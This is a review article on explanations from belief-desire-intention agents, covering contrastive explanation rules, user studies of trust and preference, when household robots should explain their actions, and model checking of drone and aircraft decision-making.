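1. Desires: it collects the goals above X, leaving out any goal that offers a choice, because the option chosen is more informative. "I want kitchen coffee" already implies "I want coffee".
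2. Beliefs that made X possible: it collects the preconditions of X and of the actions before it, along with the conditions on the branches that lead to X. It leaves out a precondition that the agent's own earlier action brought about. An agent buying coffee at the shop does not need to mention that it was at the shop, since it had just gone there.
3. Beliefs that ruled out alternatives: at each choice above X, it collects the failed condition of every option that was unavailable.
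4. Valuings: at each choice above X, it notes that the agent preferred the option it took to every other option that was available.

Rules 3 and 4 apply in full only when the agent may pick any available option. If the agent must try the options in a set order, the program reports failed conditions only for earlier options, and reports no valuings. If the options exclude one another, it reports neither, because the chosen option's condition already determines the choice.

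Suppose the agent gets its own staff card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. It had money and could have borrowed a colleague's card, but Ann was out. Somebody asks, "Why did you get your own card?" The rules produce six factors, listed in the first column below.

| Factor | Where it comes from | Still included if the foil is "a colleague's card"? |
|---|---|---|
| Desire: kitchen coffee | The goal above getting a card | No |
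| Belief: I have my own card | The condition for getting it | Yes |
| Belief: a staff card is available | The condition for the kitchen option | No |
| Belief: Ann is not in her office | The failed condition of the office option | No |
| Valuing: my own card over a colleague's | The choice between cards | Yes |
| Valuing: kitchen coffee over shop coffee | The choice between kinds of coffee | No |

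The last column covers the case where the person names a foil and asks, "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?" Winikoff uses the foil to filter the reasons. Both cards lead to kitchen coffee, so factors above the choice between cards can't explain the difference, and the program drops them. It also drops the preconditions of earlier actions. Winikoff bases this on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, reasoning that someone who asks about one action presumably found everything before it unsurprising. The two remaining factors are that the agent has its own card and that it prefers to use it.

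How many factors the explanation leaves out depends on the foil. If the person asks why the agent got its card instead of going to the shop, the two courses of action split at the top of the tree, so the same rules return all six factors. These include Ann's absence, which has nothing to do with the shop, and the preference between cards, which the person did not ask about. If the person has a foil in mind but does not name it, the program combines the answers for every possible foil, which here again gives all six. Unlike Ex-Plan, which looks for an event that blocked the alternative, Winikoff's rules can also explain a choice between two options that were both open.

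On larger trees, the answer is usually much shorter when the question names a foil, the alternative to the agent's chosen action. Winikoff generated 1000 random trees, each with at least 20 nodes, and compared full and contrastive answers for every action and every valid foil. Once the full answer had more than ten factors, the typical contrastive answer stopped growing with it. Contrastive answers were also much shorter on trees for an elevator controller and a logistics program.

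The 2026 version can misreport the agent's reasons, because its fourth rule infers a preference from the agent's choice. In the example, the agent could have gone to the shop but went to the kitchen, so the rule produces the explanation that it prefers kitchen coffee. Jo's stored preferences in the 2021 paper are the reverse. The simpler 2026 tree omits those preferences, although Winikoff notes that a designer can easily add them. Without them, "prefer" means only that the other option was available and the agent did not take it. A Jason agent that took a plan only because it was listed first would therefore report a preference it does not have, unless the designer had marked the choice as made in a set order.

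The 2021 method includes two further kinds of factor. A link explains an action by a later action it makes possible, such as going to the kitchen to get coffee there. A failure factor covers plans that went wrong. Suppose Jo sets out for Ann's office to get pod coffee, finds that she has left for a meeting, and goes to the shop instead. The explanation then includes his money, his preference for good coffee, and the failed attempt to get pod coffee.

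### Which reasons people prefer

These rules can produce more reasons than people want to read, so a designer has to know which ones matter to them. The first user studies compared goals with beliefs as reasons. *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023) builds on three groups of these studies.

- Joost Broekens and colleagues (2010) had 30 people rate explanations from an agent making pancakes. People generally preferred explanations that gave a goal.
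- Maaike Harbers and colleagues (2010) asked 20 people to choose among explanations of actions in a fire-fighting exercise. Goals did well, and people hardly ever chose links.
- Frank Kaptein and colleagues (2017) showed 19 adults and 19 children a robot's explanations to a fictional child with diabetes. Both groups preferred goals to beliefs, and the adults' preference was stronger.

Broekens and Harbers also found an exception. When an action was one of several ways to reach a goal, people found a belief more helpful. This makes sense because the goal is the same whichever option the agent takes, so it cannot explain the choice. A belief can explain the choice if it rules out the other options. If several options remain open, only a preference can explain the choice, and none of these early studies included preferences.

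Winikoff and colleagues used the coffee example in the first survey to include valuings. They recruited 109 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them to rank five explanations. The two most popular were a valuing combined with beliefs, and a specific comparison such as "This coffee is better than the kitchen and cheaper than in the shop". Both ranked above the goal-and-belief format that Harbers had used. The vague claim that this was the best possible coffee available came last in two of the three groups. In the third group, the agent had bought coffee at the shop, and there the claim was a fairly good explanation. People apparently want to know what the agent compared, not just that it had a preference.

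Winikoff and Sidorenko then tested the components separately. They asked 74 people, many of them recruited through university lectures and email lists, to imagine a phone assistant called SAM. Its user typically walks home, or cycles if a bicycle is available, but can also take the bus if there is money for the fare. One afternoon SAM buys a bus ticket without being asked, and the surprised user presses a "please explain" button.

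The longest explanation had five parts: two beliefs (no bicycle was available, and money was available), a valuing (the bus was faster than walking, and SAM believed that speed mattered most to the user), a link (SAM needed to buy a ticket so that the user could take the bus), and a desire (to let the user catch the bus). The other four explanations were shorter: the beliefs with the valuing, the valuing alone, the beliefs alone, and the beliefs with the desire.

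People most liked the explanation that combined beliefs with the valuing. The full explanation and the valuing alone tied for second, and the two explanations without a valuing came last. Winikoff and Sidorenko used these rankings to estimate how each component changes the odds that a person prefers an explanation, with the other components held constant.

| Component | Change in the odds of preference | Odds multiplied by |
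|---|---|---|
| Valuing | +1002% | 11.0 |
| Belief | +127% | 2.3 |
| Desire | +72% | 1.7 |
| Link | −69% | 0.3 |

An increase of 1002% turns even odds into odds of 11 to 1. That figure is probably too high. Winikoff and Sidorenko also estimated the popularity of each whole explanation, and two of the explanations differ only in the valuing. On the logarithmic scale of the model, the gap between those two is

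$$0.475 - (-1.077) = 1.552, \qquad e^{1.552} \approx 4.7$$

whereas the estimate by component is 2.4, and $e^{2.4}$ is about 11. Both estimates come from the same rankings and ought to agree. Even the lower one puts valuings well ahead of beliefs and desires, which did not differ significantly from each other.

The bus scenario also favours valuings. The user could always have walked, so only the valuing explains why SAM chose the bus over walking, and the missing bicycle and the money for the fare do not. If beliefs ruled out every alternative, valuings might well lose much of their lead. The result for links is uncertain for another reason. Winikoff and Sidorenko acknowledge that the only explanation with a link was also the longest, so people may have disliked its length. But length alone does not explain the rankings, because the explanation with only beliefs was among the least popular.

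This survey provides little evidence about trust. Its only question about trust in SAM was whether people trusted it because it could give a relevant explanation, and nobody saw SAM without explanations. The answers correlated moderately (0.46) with people's general trust in technology, which Winikoff and Sidorenko measured before introducing SAM.

### Contrastive, full or no explanation

Winikoff's 2026 experiment included a group that received no explanations. He recruited people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and received 161 responses. He removed 12 people who failed both attention checks, 18 who failed one, and 27 whose answers to a short question about trust disagreed too much with their answers to a longer set, which left 104. The last step is slightly worrying because it selects people by their answers on trust, which is what the experiment was measuring.

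Each participant was randomly assigned to receive full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Everyone read three scenarios about a pancake robot and then three about a search-and-rescue drone. After each scenario, they rated their trust in the system and said whether it had done what it should. Those who had received explanations also rated the explanations' quality and level of detail, and how well they understood the decision. After the third scenario for each system, everyone answered six more questions about trust. At the end, all three groups saw the full and contrastive explanations side by side and picked the one they preferred.

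Winikoff had nine hypotheses. He expected people to prefer contrastive explanations to full ones, rate their quality higher and find their level of detail right more often. He also expected contrastive explanations to produce more trust than full ones, a stronger sense of understanding and more confidence that the system had acted correctly. He expected both kinds of explanation to produce more trust and more of that confidence than no explanation. He also expected trust in each system to correlate moderately with trust in technology.

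The results on preference and correctness varied by scenario.

| What the system did | Explanation people preferred | Belief that it had acted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Robot takes the ingredients from the cupboard | Contrastive | Higher with contrastive than with full |
| Robot without a mixer mixes by hand | Contrastive | Higher with contrastive than with full |
| Robot flips the pancake with a spatula | Full | Lower with full than with none |
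| Drone with a low battery heads for the charging station | Full | Lower with full than with none |
| Drone hands supplies to a first responder | No significant preference | No significant difference |
| Drone heads for the depot to collect supplies | No significant preference | No significant difference |

Ratings of quality and level of detail did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation in any scenario. People felt they understood the decision better with a contrastive explanation only when the robot mixed by hand. That was one result out of six, and its p-value was 0.04, so it could easily be chance.

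Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones, both for the robot (p = 0.009) and for the drone (p = 0.042). On a five-point scale, median trust in the robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.33 with none. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.5. Full explanations had the lowest median for both systems, 3.0 for one and 3.17 for the other. The paper is inconsistent between two passages about which figure belongs to which system, and its supplement does not resolve the discrepancy.

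Trust did not differ significantly between people who read either kind of explanation and people who read none. With only about 35 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect in either direction. But when the robot flipped the pancake and when the drone went to charge, people who had read a full explanation were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who had read none (p = 0.010 and 0.012). Contrastive explanations made no significant difference to this confidence in either case.

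The data supported the last hypothesis. General trust in technology correlated with trust in the system, at 0.52 for the robot and 0.38 for the drone. A good part of the trust people reported was therefore probably there before the system explained anything.

### Why the full explanations did badly

Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or too complex. He points to a similar result from Kaptein and colleagues (2019), who gave 48 children with diabetes a support system for up to three months. The children did its suggested tasks less often when the system explained them. Each explanation gave only one belief or goal, so length cannot account for that result. Kaptein and colleagues suggested that children may skip a task once they read that it teaches something they think they already know. If so, the explanations helped the children decide for themselves, although a designer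 who counted only completed tasks would have judged the explanations a failure.

The wording of the explanations may also have affected people's confidence in the robot. When the pancake robot takes the ingredients from the cupboard, its full explanation is that it has not collected the ingredients, has not collected everything it needs, wants to collect everything it needs, wants to make pancakes, and has all the ingredients at home. Each of these statements matches the tree, but a person who talked like this would seem confused. The contrastive explanation is only that all the ingredients are at home. Mean confidence that the robot had acted correctly was 2.34 out of 3 with the full explanation and 2.85 with the contrastive one.

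Shortening can also remove the reason that people wanted. In the spatula scenario, the contrastive explanation was that the robot had a spatula. The unstated foil was flipping the pancake by throwing it, so the program dropped the fact that the first side was ready. Winikoff thinks that most people were not imagining a thrown pancake, which would explain why they preferred the full version. The problem is worse in the charging scenario, where a drone has accepted a request to guide a responder, but its battery is low and it flies towards a charging station. The contrastive explanation is that it flew there instead of charging because it was not at the station. This omits the low battery, which someone waiting for a guide would surely want to know about.

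The drone's full explanations also contain a mistake. In the last two scenarios the drone has accepted a request to deliver supplies, but each full explanation gives its task as guiding the first responder. Software generated the explanations from a goal-plan tree and a person put them into English, so either step could have introduced the mistake. The contrastive explanations avoid it because they leave out the task. People rated their overall trust in the drone right after these scenarios, and anyone who noticed the wrong task had a good reason to trust it less. The lower trust in the drone may therefore be partly a reaction to false explanations. The robot's full explanations have no such mistake, so the result for the robot is more convincing.

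### Trust in systems that always work

Winikoff concludes that contrastive explanations support trust more effectively, and he describes the systems as trustworthy. The robot and the drone do something sensible in all six scenarios, so he treats more trust in them as better. But an experiment with no bad decisions can't show whether an explanation informs people or merely reassures them, because either would raise the scores. Participants also didn't have to rely on the systems. They read short descriptions and answered questions, including whether they could count on the system "to be correct all the time". A well-calibrated person should disagree with that about almost any robot, and disagreeing lowers the trust score.

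Testing calibration would require scenarios in which the system is wrong. Suppose the pancake robot's sensor misreads the pan, and the robot flips a pancake whose first side is still raw. The full explanation would include the belief that the first side is ready, which anyone looking at the pan could see is false. The contrastive explanation, "I have a spatula", would be true but would not reveal the problem. Similarly, if the coffee agent wrongly believes that Ann is out, its six-factor answer includes that belief but its two-factor answer omits it. The filter removes beliefs that do not bear on the question, whether or not they are true. Short answers could therefore raise trust in a working robot but also make a faulty one harder to detect. Winikoff's data cannot show how often that would happen.

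Winikoff recommends letting people state the foil themselves, mainly so that the explanation fits what they expected, and this would help here too. A person who suspected the pan could name a better foil by asking why the robot flipped the pancake instead of waiting. If waiting were an option in the tree, the answer should include the belief about the first side. This works only for people who already have some idea of what might be wrong.

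Another experiment that Winikoff cites came closer to measuring whether explanations help people judge a system. Daniel Omeiza and colleagues (2021) gave people explanations of a self-driving car's behaviour, including in collisions and near misses, and tested how well they could work out who was accountable, a task with better and worse answers. People who received contrastive explanations did significantly better at this than people who received ordinary "why" explanations, though their understanding did not significantly improve. Adding faulty pancakes to Winikoff's design, with the same three groups, would show whether people who read explanations lower their trust when that is warranted.

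## A kitchen robot: when to explain and how much

The beer robot and the coffee agent explain an action only when asked. A robot could also offer explanations unprompted, but people would soon tire of one that explained every step. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) proposes rules for which actions a household robot should explain and which of its beliefs and intentions it should mention.

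In the main example, a person asks a robot to clear the used cups from the kitchen table and load them into the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table, so the person expects it to go there first. Instead it goes to open the dishwasher, because it cannot do that while holding cups. The person doesn't know why the robot did this and may wonder whether it understood the request.

### Surprise and the wish for an explanation

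Wang and colleagues surveyed 33 volunteers, ranging from students to faculty, at several academic institutions. The volunteers saw a still image of a robot in a kitchen and read descriptions of household tasks, each with an action that people would probably not expect. Each volunteer answered at least three of the six scenarios, which produced 120 responses in total. For each scenario, they rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation.

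Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3. Wang and colleagues describe this as people being more than three times as likely to want one, but odds are not probabilities. Their fitted model is

$$\text{odds} = 0.22 \times 3.30^{\,s}$$

where *s* is the surprise rating. If the ratings entered the model as 1 to 5, the chance that someone wanted an explanation was 42% at a rating of 1, 71% at 2, 89% at 3, and over 95% at 4 and 5. The largest jump is from no surprise to slight surprise, so a robot that explained only its strangest actions would stay silent in many cases where people wanted to hear from it.

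The reported margin of error for the 3.3 (1.9 to 5.6) is probably too narrow, because each person gave several responses and the regression apparently treats them as if they came from 120 different people.

A larger study, *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024), supports the general idea. Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues showed 186 people 16 videos of seven kinds of situation, including errors, breaches of social norms and plain success. The participants rated several responses the robot could give, such as apologising, asking for help or explaining why it acted as it did. Explaining why was one of the two highest-rated responses in every kind of situation except plain success.

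People also want explanations for reasons other than surprise. Han, Phillips and Yanco (2021), in *The Need for Verbal Robot Explanations*, showed 366 people a video of a robot that fails to hand over a cup. The viewers did not know that the cup was slightly out of reach. In the six versions of the video, the robot did nothing, looked at the cup, or looked at it and repeatedly moved its arm towards it, with or without shaking its head. People wanted an explanation in every version, and the main results held when the researchers repeated the study 15 months later. The gestures did not help much, and viewers took the headshake for disobedience.

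Han and Yanco (2020), in *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures*, sorted the reasons viewers gave for wanting an explanation. About 26% mentioned an expectation the robot had not met. Another 22% wanted to confirm that the robot would do the task, would do it correctly or was capable of it, and 12% wanted to fix the robot or have someone else fix it. The last two groups want to know what the robot can do, which Lee and See would call information about performance.

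The same interest appears when people write their own questions. For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) collected 1,893 questions from 100 people who had watched or read about robots doing housework. Only 9.8% were why-questions, and 28% of those named an alternative, so an explanation method that needs an alternative would usually have to guess it. People also rated how important it was that a robot could answer each question.

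| Type of question | Example | Importance (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Potential issues | What happens if the robot drops a piece of clothing? | 4.01 |
| Why | Why did it put the eggs in the fridge? | 3.58 |
| Mental states | What does it believe is part of cleaning the room? | 3.53 |

Why-questions and questions about mental states had the lowest ratings of the twelve types. Why-questions probably rated low partly because the videos showed no errors or breaches of social norms. But a list of current beliefs and intentions would not answer the questions about potential issues. To find out what a BDI robot would do after dropping a shirt, someone would have to check whether its plan library has a plan for that.

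### Six explanations for an open dishwasher

Wang and colleagues also asked their volunteers to rate how useful six explanations were for each scenario, from 1 to 5. The explanations below paraphrase those for the dishwasher scenario, and the scores are averages over all scenarios.

| Type of explanation | Content in the dishwasher scenario | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Key contextual factors | The dishwasher is closed, the robot can't open it with its hands full, and it is opening it now | 4.38 |
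| Key factors and the next step | The same, and the robot will then fetch the cups | 4.06 |
| Extensive beliefs | Used cups are on the table and belong in the dishwasher, which is closed, and the robot can't open it with its hands full | 3.88 |
| Extensive intentions | The robot intends to open the dishwasher, load the cups, close the door and start the machine | 3.34 |
| High-level goal | The robot's task is to put the used cups in the dishwasher | 1.59 |
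| Bare action | The robot is opening the dishwasher now | 1.53 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that people want concise explanations containing the few facts that mattered. They are probably right, but the comparison doesn't separate length from content. In the dishwasher scenario, the three highest-rated explanations all mention that the robot can't open the door with its hands full, and the three lowest-rated do not. The list of intentions may have scored poorly because it lacked this fact, not because it was long. The list of beliefs has only four entries, and it also omits the action. Nobody rated the full contents of a robot's belief store, which could run to hundreds of entries.

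The top two explanations give the fairest test of length because they differ only in whether they include the next step. Adding that step lowered the average by 0.32 points. Wang and colleagues call the step redundant, although someone about to walk over to the table might find it useful. They report no test of whether any of the differences between explanations could be due to chance.

*Automated Rationale Generation* (2019) found that participants preferred more detail. When a robot did something unexpected that was not a failure, they liked a "complete-view" explanation because the detail about the robot's strategy helped them follow its thinking. The two findings are compatible if people object to being told what they already know rather than to length.

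This would also explain why the high-level goal did so badly in the dishwasher scenario. The goal there is the order that the person has just given, so repeating it tells them nothing. Goals did nearly as well as beliefs in Kopecka, Such and Luck (2024), *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*, in which 468 people in the UK rated explanations for 28 actions of a domestic robot. Each person rated seven explanations of each type from 1 to 7, so the highest possible total for a type was 49. The median total was 42 for a goal combined with a belief, 38 for a belief, 36 for a goal and 20 for a restatement of the action.

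Stating only the action can also work better than it did in the kitchen. Stange and Kopp (2020), in *Effects of a Social Robot's Self-Explanations*, found that stating what a social robot was doing worked about as well as giving a reason for it, and that combining the two worked best. Perhaps viewers could not easily tell what that robot was doing, whereas anyone can see a dishwasher door opening. All of the explanations in this study also made the robot's behaviour seem more desirable, even the ones that gave no reason, which is slightly worrying if explanations are meant to help people judge a robot.

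### Two algorithms and a test run

Wang and colleagues turned their findings into two algorithms and built a prototype in Jason, the platform that runs the beer robot. The first algorithm determines when to explain. For each action *a*, the program stores a set *N*(*a*) of the actions the person expects next. If the robot's next action is not in the set, the program triggers an explanation and adds the action to the set. A robot that starts with empty sets explains each new pair of consecutive actions once. A designer can fill in common pairs beforehand, such as opening a door and going through it, or keep separate sets for each member of a household.

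Suppose the robot has just acknowledged the request, and the set for that action contains only going to the table. If the robot goes to the dishwasher instead, it needs to explain why to the person. It can then open the door without an explanation, because opening the door is in the set for going to the dishwasher.

The pseudocode would probably miss the first of these, because it compares only neighbouring actions within a plan, and going to the dishwasher seems to be the first step of the plan for opening it. Elsewhere Wang and colleagues describe comparing each action with the last one, which would catch this case if the comparison carried over between plans.

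The second algorithm selects what to include. The plan for opening the dishwasher is part of a larger plan for putting away a used cup, and each plan has its own conditions. Wang and colleagues describe the algorithm as having three steps.

1. It collects the conditions of the current plan and of every plan above it:

$$\Gamma_i = \gamma(\pi_i) \cup \bigcup_{\pi \in P(\pi_i)} \gamma(\pi)$$

Here $\gamma(\pi)$ stands for the conditions of a plan, $\pi_i$ is the current plan, and $P(\pi_i)$ is the set of plans above it. One condition is that the dishwasher is closed.

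2. It goes through the remaining actions of the current plan until it finds one that changes a collected condition. Going to the dishwasher changes none of them, but opening the door does.

3. It returns the conditions and the actions up to that point. In English, the explanation would be that the dishwasher is closed and the robot is going there to open it.

The pseudocode leaves out the term $\gamma(\pi_i)$ and collects conditions only from the plans above $\pi_i$. The opening plan's name ("open dishwasher if needed") suggests that the closed door is a condition of that plan itself. If so, the program would miss the most relevant belief, that the door is closed.

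Even with this corrected, the explanation does not mention that the robot needs free hands. It gives the reason for opening the dishwasher but not for doing so *before* fetching the cups, which was the surprising part. In the model that Wang and colleagues use, having free hands would naturally be a precondition of the door-opening action, but the algorithm collects only the conditions of plans. Winikoff's rules for the coffee agent do collect preconditions. A programmer could also write this requirement into a plan's conditions, but might equally put the steps in the right order without recording the reason.

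The volunteers gave the 4.38 rating to explanations that the researchers had written for the survey. Wang and colleagues tested the algorithms only by running the prototype in a simulated household, and nobody rated the prototype's output.

The first algorithm has another weakness. After one explanation, it counts going straight to the dishwasher as expected. Suppose that a week later the door is already open, but the robot wrongly believes it is closed. The robot makes the same trip without explaining why, although an explanation would reveal the mistake. Storing the reason with the pair of actions would fix this, because the program could then explain a familiar action whenever the reason for it was new.

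One advantage of the design is that the explanation comes before the robot acts. LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) found in *Reactive or Proactive?* that people trusted a robot more when it explained a problem in advance than when it explained it after failing.

### A stated reason and the recovery of trust

Wang and colleagues asked about usefulness, not trust. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured trust repeatedly while 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot declined to help with a fire because it was helping a bystander leave the building, out of the player's sight. Half the players saw only the message "I'm busy," while the rest read that the robot had to help someone evacuate first. In both groups the robot was available again after 30 seconds.

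| Average trust (1 to 10) | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a reason | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |

The reason did little to reduce the initial drop in trust, but by the end trust had almost fully recovered in the group that received the reason. The difference between the groups at that point was statistically significant (p = 0.026).

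Players also filled in a 20-question survey about trust before and after the game. Their scores fell by 5.8 points with the reason and by 6.4 without it. These falls are almost the same size, so the survey provides little evidence that the reason helped, although Webb and colleagues emphasise that only the second was significant.

The reason the robot gave was always true, but the players could not check it. A robot that falsely claimed a bystander was there would presumably have regained just as much trust.

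### Deciding what to leave out

The kitchen survey suggests that people would find a few well-chosen facts more useful than a display of everything the robot believes and intends, even though the full display would literally be the most transparent. The researchers chose the facts for the survey by hand, while in the prototype the choice depends on how the programmer divided the robot's work into plans and which conditions each plan contains.

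Spillner, Zargham and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Uncommon Ground*, propose explaining an action with the fact most likely to be new to the person. In their example, a robot puts a birthday cake outside on the patio table. If its owner asks why, the answer that the cake has to stay cool is true but useless, because the owner already knows that. The owner may not know that the cake is too big for the fridge, or that it is cold outside. The robot would use a record of their earlier interactions to estimate which facts the owner doesn't know.

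This rule would probably give a better answer in the kitchen than the algorithm does. The person can see that the dishwasher is closed but may not know that the robot needs free hands, so the robot would mention only its hands. The next time, it could leave that out too.

But the rule depends on the robot's estimate of what the person knows. Suppose the cups on the table are clean and the robot wrongly believes that they are used. The person asked it to collect used cups, so the robot would assume the person shares this belief and leave it out of the explanation. The explanation that scored highest in the survey omits it too. The list of four beliefs includes it, so a person in the kitchen could look at the cups and correct the robot. The volunteers worked from a still image and a written description, and in the dishwasher scenario the cups were in fact used, so their ratings probably did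 not reflect this advantage of the longer list.

A designer could show the short explanation first and keep the full list one tap away. But participants in Han, Phillips and Yanco's study wanted a concise summary and only a few follow-up questions, so many people would probably never open the list.

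## Unmanned aircraft: reporting task status and proving decisions

Someone working with a drone that has flown out of sight usually has only its reports to rely on, whereas a person who doubts the kitchen robot's beliefs can look at the cups. *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2021) describes a person and a drone surveying a site together. The drone takes images and retrieves objects, and the person interprets what it finds. Before analysing an area, the person needs to know whether the drone has finished it or how much is left. If the engine fails, the person needs to know at once.

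A BDI agent's stored states make such reports easy to produce. They also let software check every decision the agent could reach, and so prove before the first flight that the agent never makes certain mistakes. This is probably the strongest technical argument for building agents from explicit beliefs and intentions, though much depends on what the software proves.

### Success, failure and progress

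Archibald and colleagues work with CAN (Conceptual Agent Notation), a language for BDI agents. It contains everything in AgentSpeak, the language behind the beer robot, and adds ways to recover when a plan fails. A CAN program drops an intention that can take no further step, whether the plan is finished or stuck, and the original version of CAN doesn't record which. A display could therefore show that the drone no longer intends to fetch a package, but not whether it succeeded.

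The extended language gives each task an identifier and a label. A task is "pending" before the agent takes it up and "active" while the agent works on it. It ends as a "success" if the plan runs to its end, or as a "failure" if the agent gets stuck with steps left.

The example program has five plans for retrieving an object.

| Plans | Condition | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Routes 1, 2 and 3 (one plan each) | The drone believes that its engine and sensor both work | Take off, reach the destination by this route, retrieve the object |
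| Return | The drone believes that its sensor is faulty | Return to base |
| Park | The drone believes that its engine is faulty | Land and park |

If a fault appears during the flight, the route plan fails and the drone switches to the plan for that fault. If the sensor fails, for example, the drone flies back to base, which completes the return plan. Under Archibald and colleagues' published rules, a task succeeds when its plan has run to its end, so the display would report a successful retrieval even though the drone returned without the object. Jason's "goal achieved" has the same flaw. CAN has a construct that ends a goal only when the agent believes a stated condition holds, and the program uses it for reaching the destination. A designer could also use it to require that the drone has the object.

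The display also estimates progress. Before the program runs, software lists every path through the task's goal-plan tree, the kind of diagram that the coffee agent used. Progress is the agent's position on its current path divided by the length of that path. In a small example, a task has one plan with two actions and another with three. The task and the chosen plan count as elements too, so the shorter path has four elements and the longer one has five. After the first action of the shorter plan, progress is

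$$\frac{3}{4} = 75\%$$

If that action fails, the agent goes back and selects the longer plan. It has then completed only the first two elements of a five-element path, so the display drops to 40%, which is accurate but may discourage a person watching it.

The estimate is less useful for planning one's time. The drone's retrieval has seven elements when counted in the same way, and take-off is the third, so the display would show 43% when the drone had only just taken off. Archibald and colleagues acknowledge that actions differ in length and that a realistic estimate would need more knowledge of the task. Their method also excludes plans that call themselves, as three of the beer robot's seven plans do, because the paths could then be endless.

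To direct the person's attention, the designer writes a separate list of rules, called a motivation library. Each rule pairs a state of the world with a task that the agent should adopt when it believes the state holds. The drone's only rule is that if it believes it has parked itself, it adopts the task of sending its position to the person, who can then collect it. An engine failure therefore produces a message, but after a sensor failure the person would see only the word "success". A designer could fix this by adding a rule, without changing the flight plans.

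### Proving that the labels are right

Archibald and colleagues then tested whether the labels always match the state of the program. They translated the rules of CAN into bigraphs, a notation by the computer scientist Robin Milner that represents a system as parts nested inside one another and linked together. The tool BigraphER used this translation to generate all 44 states the drone program could reach and the 44 transitions between them. They then used PRISM, a model checker, to test whether statements about the program hold on every possible path through it. The following statements all held.

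- A task in progress never has the label "pending".
- If a plan runs to its end, its task eventually gets the label "success" and not "failure".
- If a plan gets stuck with steps left, its task eventually gets the label "failure" and not "success".
- There is always a path on which the reported progress matches the true figure.
- If the drone believes that it has parked, the task of sending its position eventually joins its desires.

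In logical notation, the statement about success has the form

$$\mathbf{A}\,[\,\text{finished} \Rightarrow \mathbf{F}(\text{success} \wedge \neg\,\text{failure})\,]$$

where **A** means "on all paths" and **F** means "eventually".

This is much better evidence of fidelity than a few sample logs, because it covers every state the program can reach. But "finished" in the formula means the plan has run out of steps, so the proof guarantees that the drone will report success after returning to base with a broken sensor. The statement about parking is also weaker than it may sound, since a task can be added to the drone's desires without any message reaching the person. Archibald and colleagues had not yet asked people which states they would want to see, but planned a survey to find out.

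### Checking every decision in advance

Model checking can cover an agent's decisions as well as its reports. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) divides an autonomous system into two parts. A control system does the continuous work, such as keeping a satellite in position. A BDI agent makes the decisions a human pilot or operator would otherwise make. Software between them turns measurements into beliefs, so exact coordinates might become the belief that the vehicle is close enough to where it should be.

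An older approach models the decisions, the controls and the physical surroundings together and asks whether anything bad can ever happen. Such models become unmanageable as the decisions get more complex. They also depend on assumptions about how the world behaves, and these can lie so deep in the model that even the people who built it overlook them. Dennis and colleagues ask instead whether the agent ever deliberately chooses something that it believes to be unsafe. They replace the statement

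$$\Box\,\neg\,\text{bad} \qquad \text{with} \qquad \Box\,B_{agent}\,\neg\,\text{bad}$$

The box means "at all future moments" and *B* means "believes". The statement on the left is about the world, while the one on the right is about the agent's beliefs, which are recorded and finite in number.

The check works as follows.

1. The researchers list everything that the agent's sensors and incoming messages could tell it.
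2. A model checker called Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) runs the agent's own program, not a simplified copy. It can return to an earlier state and try a different branch.
3. As the program goes through its reasoning cycle, the checker supplies every combination of percepts. Ten yes-or-no percepts already give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations at a single step.
4. In each state, the checker reads the agent's stored beliefs, goals and intentions and tests the property. If the property fails, the checker stops and reports how the agent got there. If it never fails, the checker has proved it for that program.

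Some of the combinations could never occur in reality, but including them means nobody has to predict how the world will behave. If an impossible combination causes a false alarm, the researchers can exclude it by adding an explicit assumption.

The checker needs an exact definition of each state. An agent counts as intending something if it has it as a goal and has selected a plan that can achieve it. Dennis and colleagues use this in a rule for a robot that searches collapsed buildings:

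$$B\,\text{found\_human} \Rightarrow \Diamond\,(B\,\text{is\_free} \vee I\,\text{make\_free})$$

The diamond means "at some future moment" and *I* means "intends". If the robot believes it has found a trapped person, eventually it either believes the person is free or intends to free them.

### An aircraft and the Rules of the Air

A regulator certifying a conventional aircraft can leave many things to the pilot, but in an unmanned aircraft someone has to certify the software that takes over the pilot's work. British guidance required unmanned aircraft to be as safe as manned ones, to behave equivalently and to be transparent to other airspace users. *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (Webster, Cameron and colleagues, 2014) therefore tested a BDI agent against the rules pilots have to follow.

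The agent, called the Executive, flies a simulated aircraft from the ramp at one airport to the ramp at another. It regularly checks the other systems on board for updates, including the fuel gauge, the route planner, the link to air traffic control and the sensor that detects other aircraft. Webster and colleagues wrote 23 properties it should satisfy. Some come from the official Rules of the Air, and others come from interviews with experts about airmanship, the things competent pilots do without a written rule, such as checking the fuel before taxiing.

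Under one of the official rules, two aircraft that approach each other head-on must both turn right. The property for this rule is

$$\Box\,\big(B(\text{exec}, \text{intruderAircraft}) \Rightarrow \Diamond\,B(\text{exec}, \text{flightPhase(emergencyAvoid)})\big)$$

In words, whenever the Executive believes that another aircraft is on a collision course, it will eventually believe that it has entered its "emergency avoid" phase. There is a belief on both sides because the Executive records this decision as a belief about its own phase of flight. For an agent that recorded it as an intention, the property would be

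$$\Box\,(B\,\text{collision\_risk} \Rightarrow \Diamond\,I\,\text{evade})$$

which means that whenever the agent believes there is a risk of collision, it eventually intends to evade.

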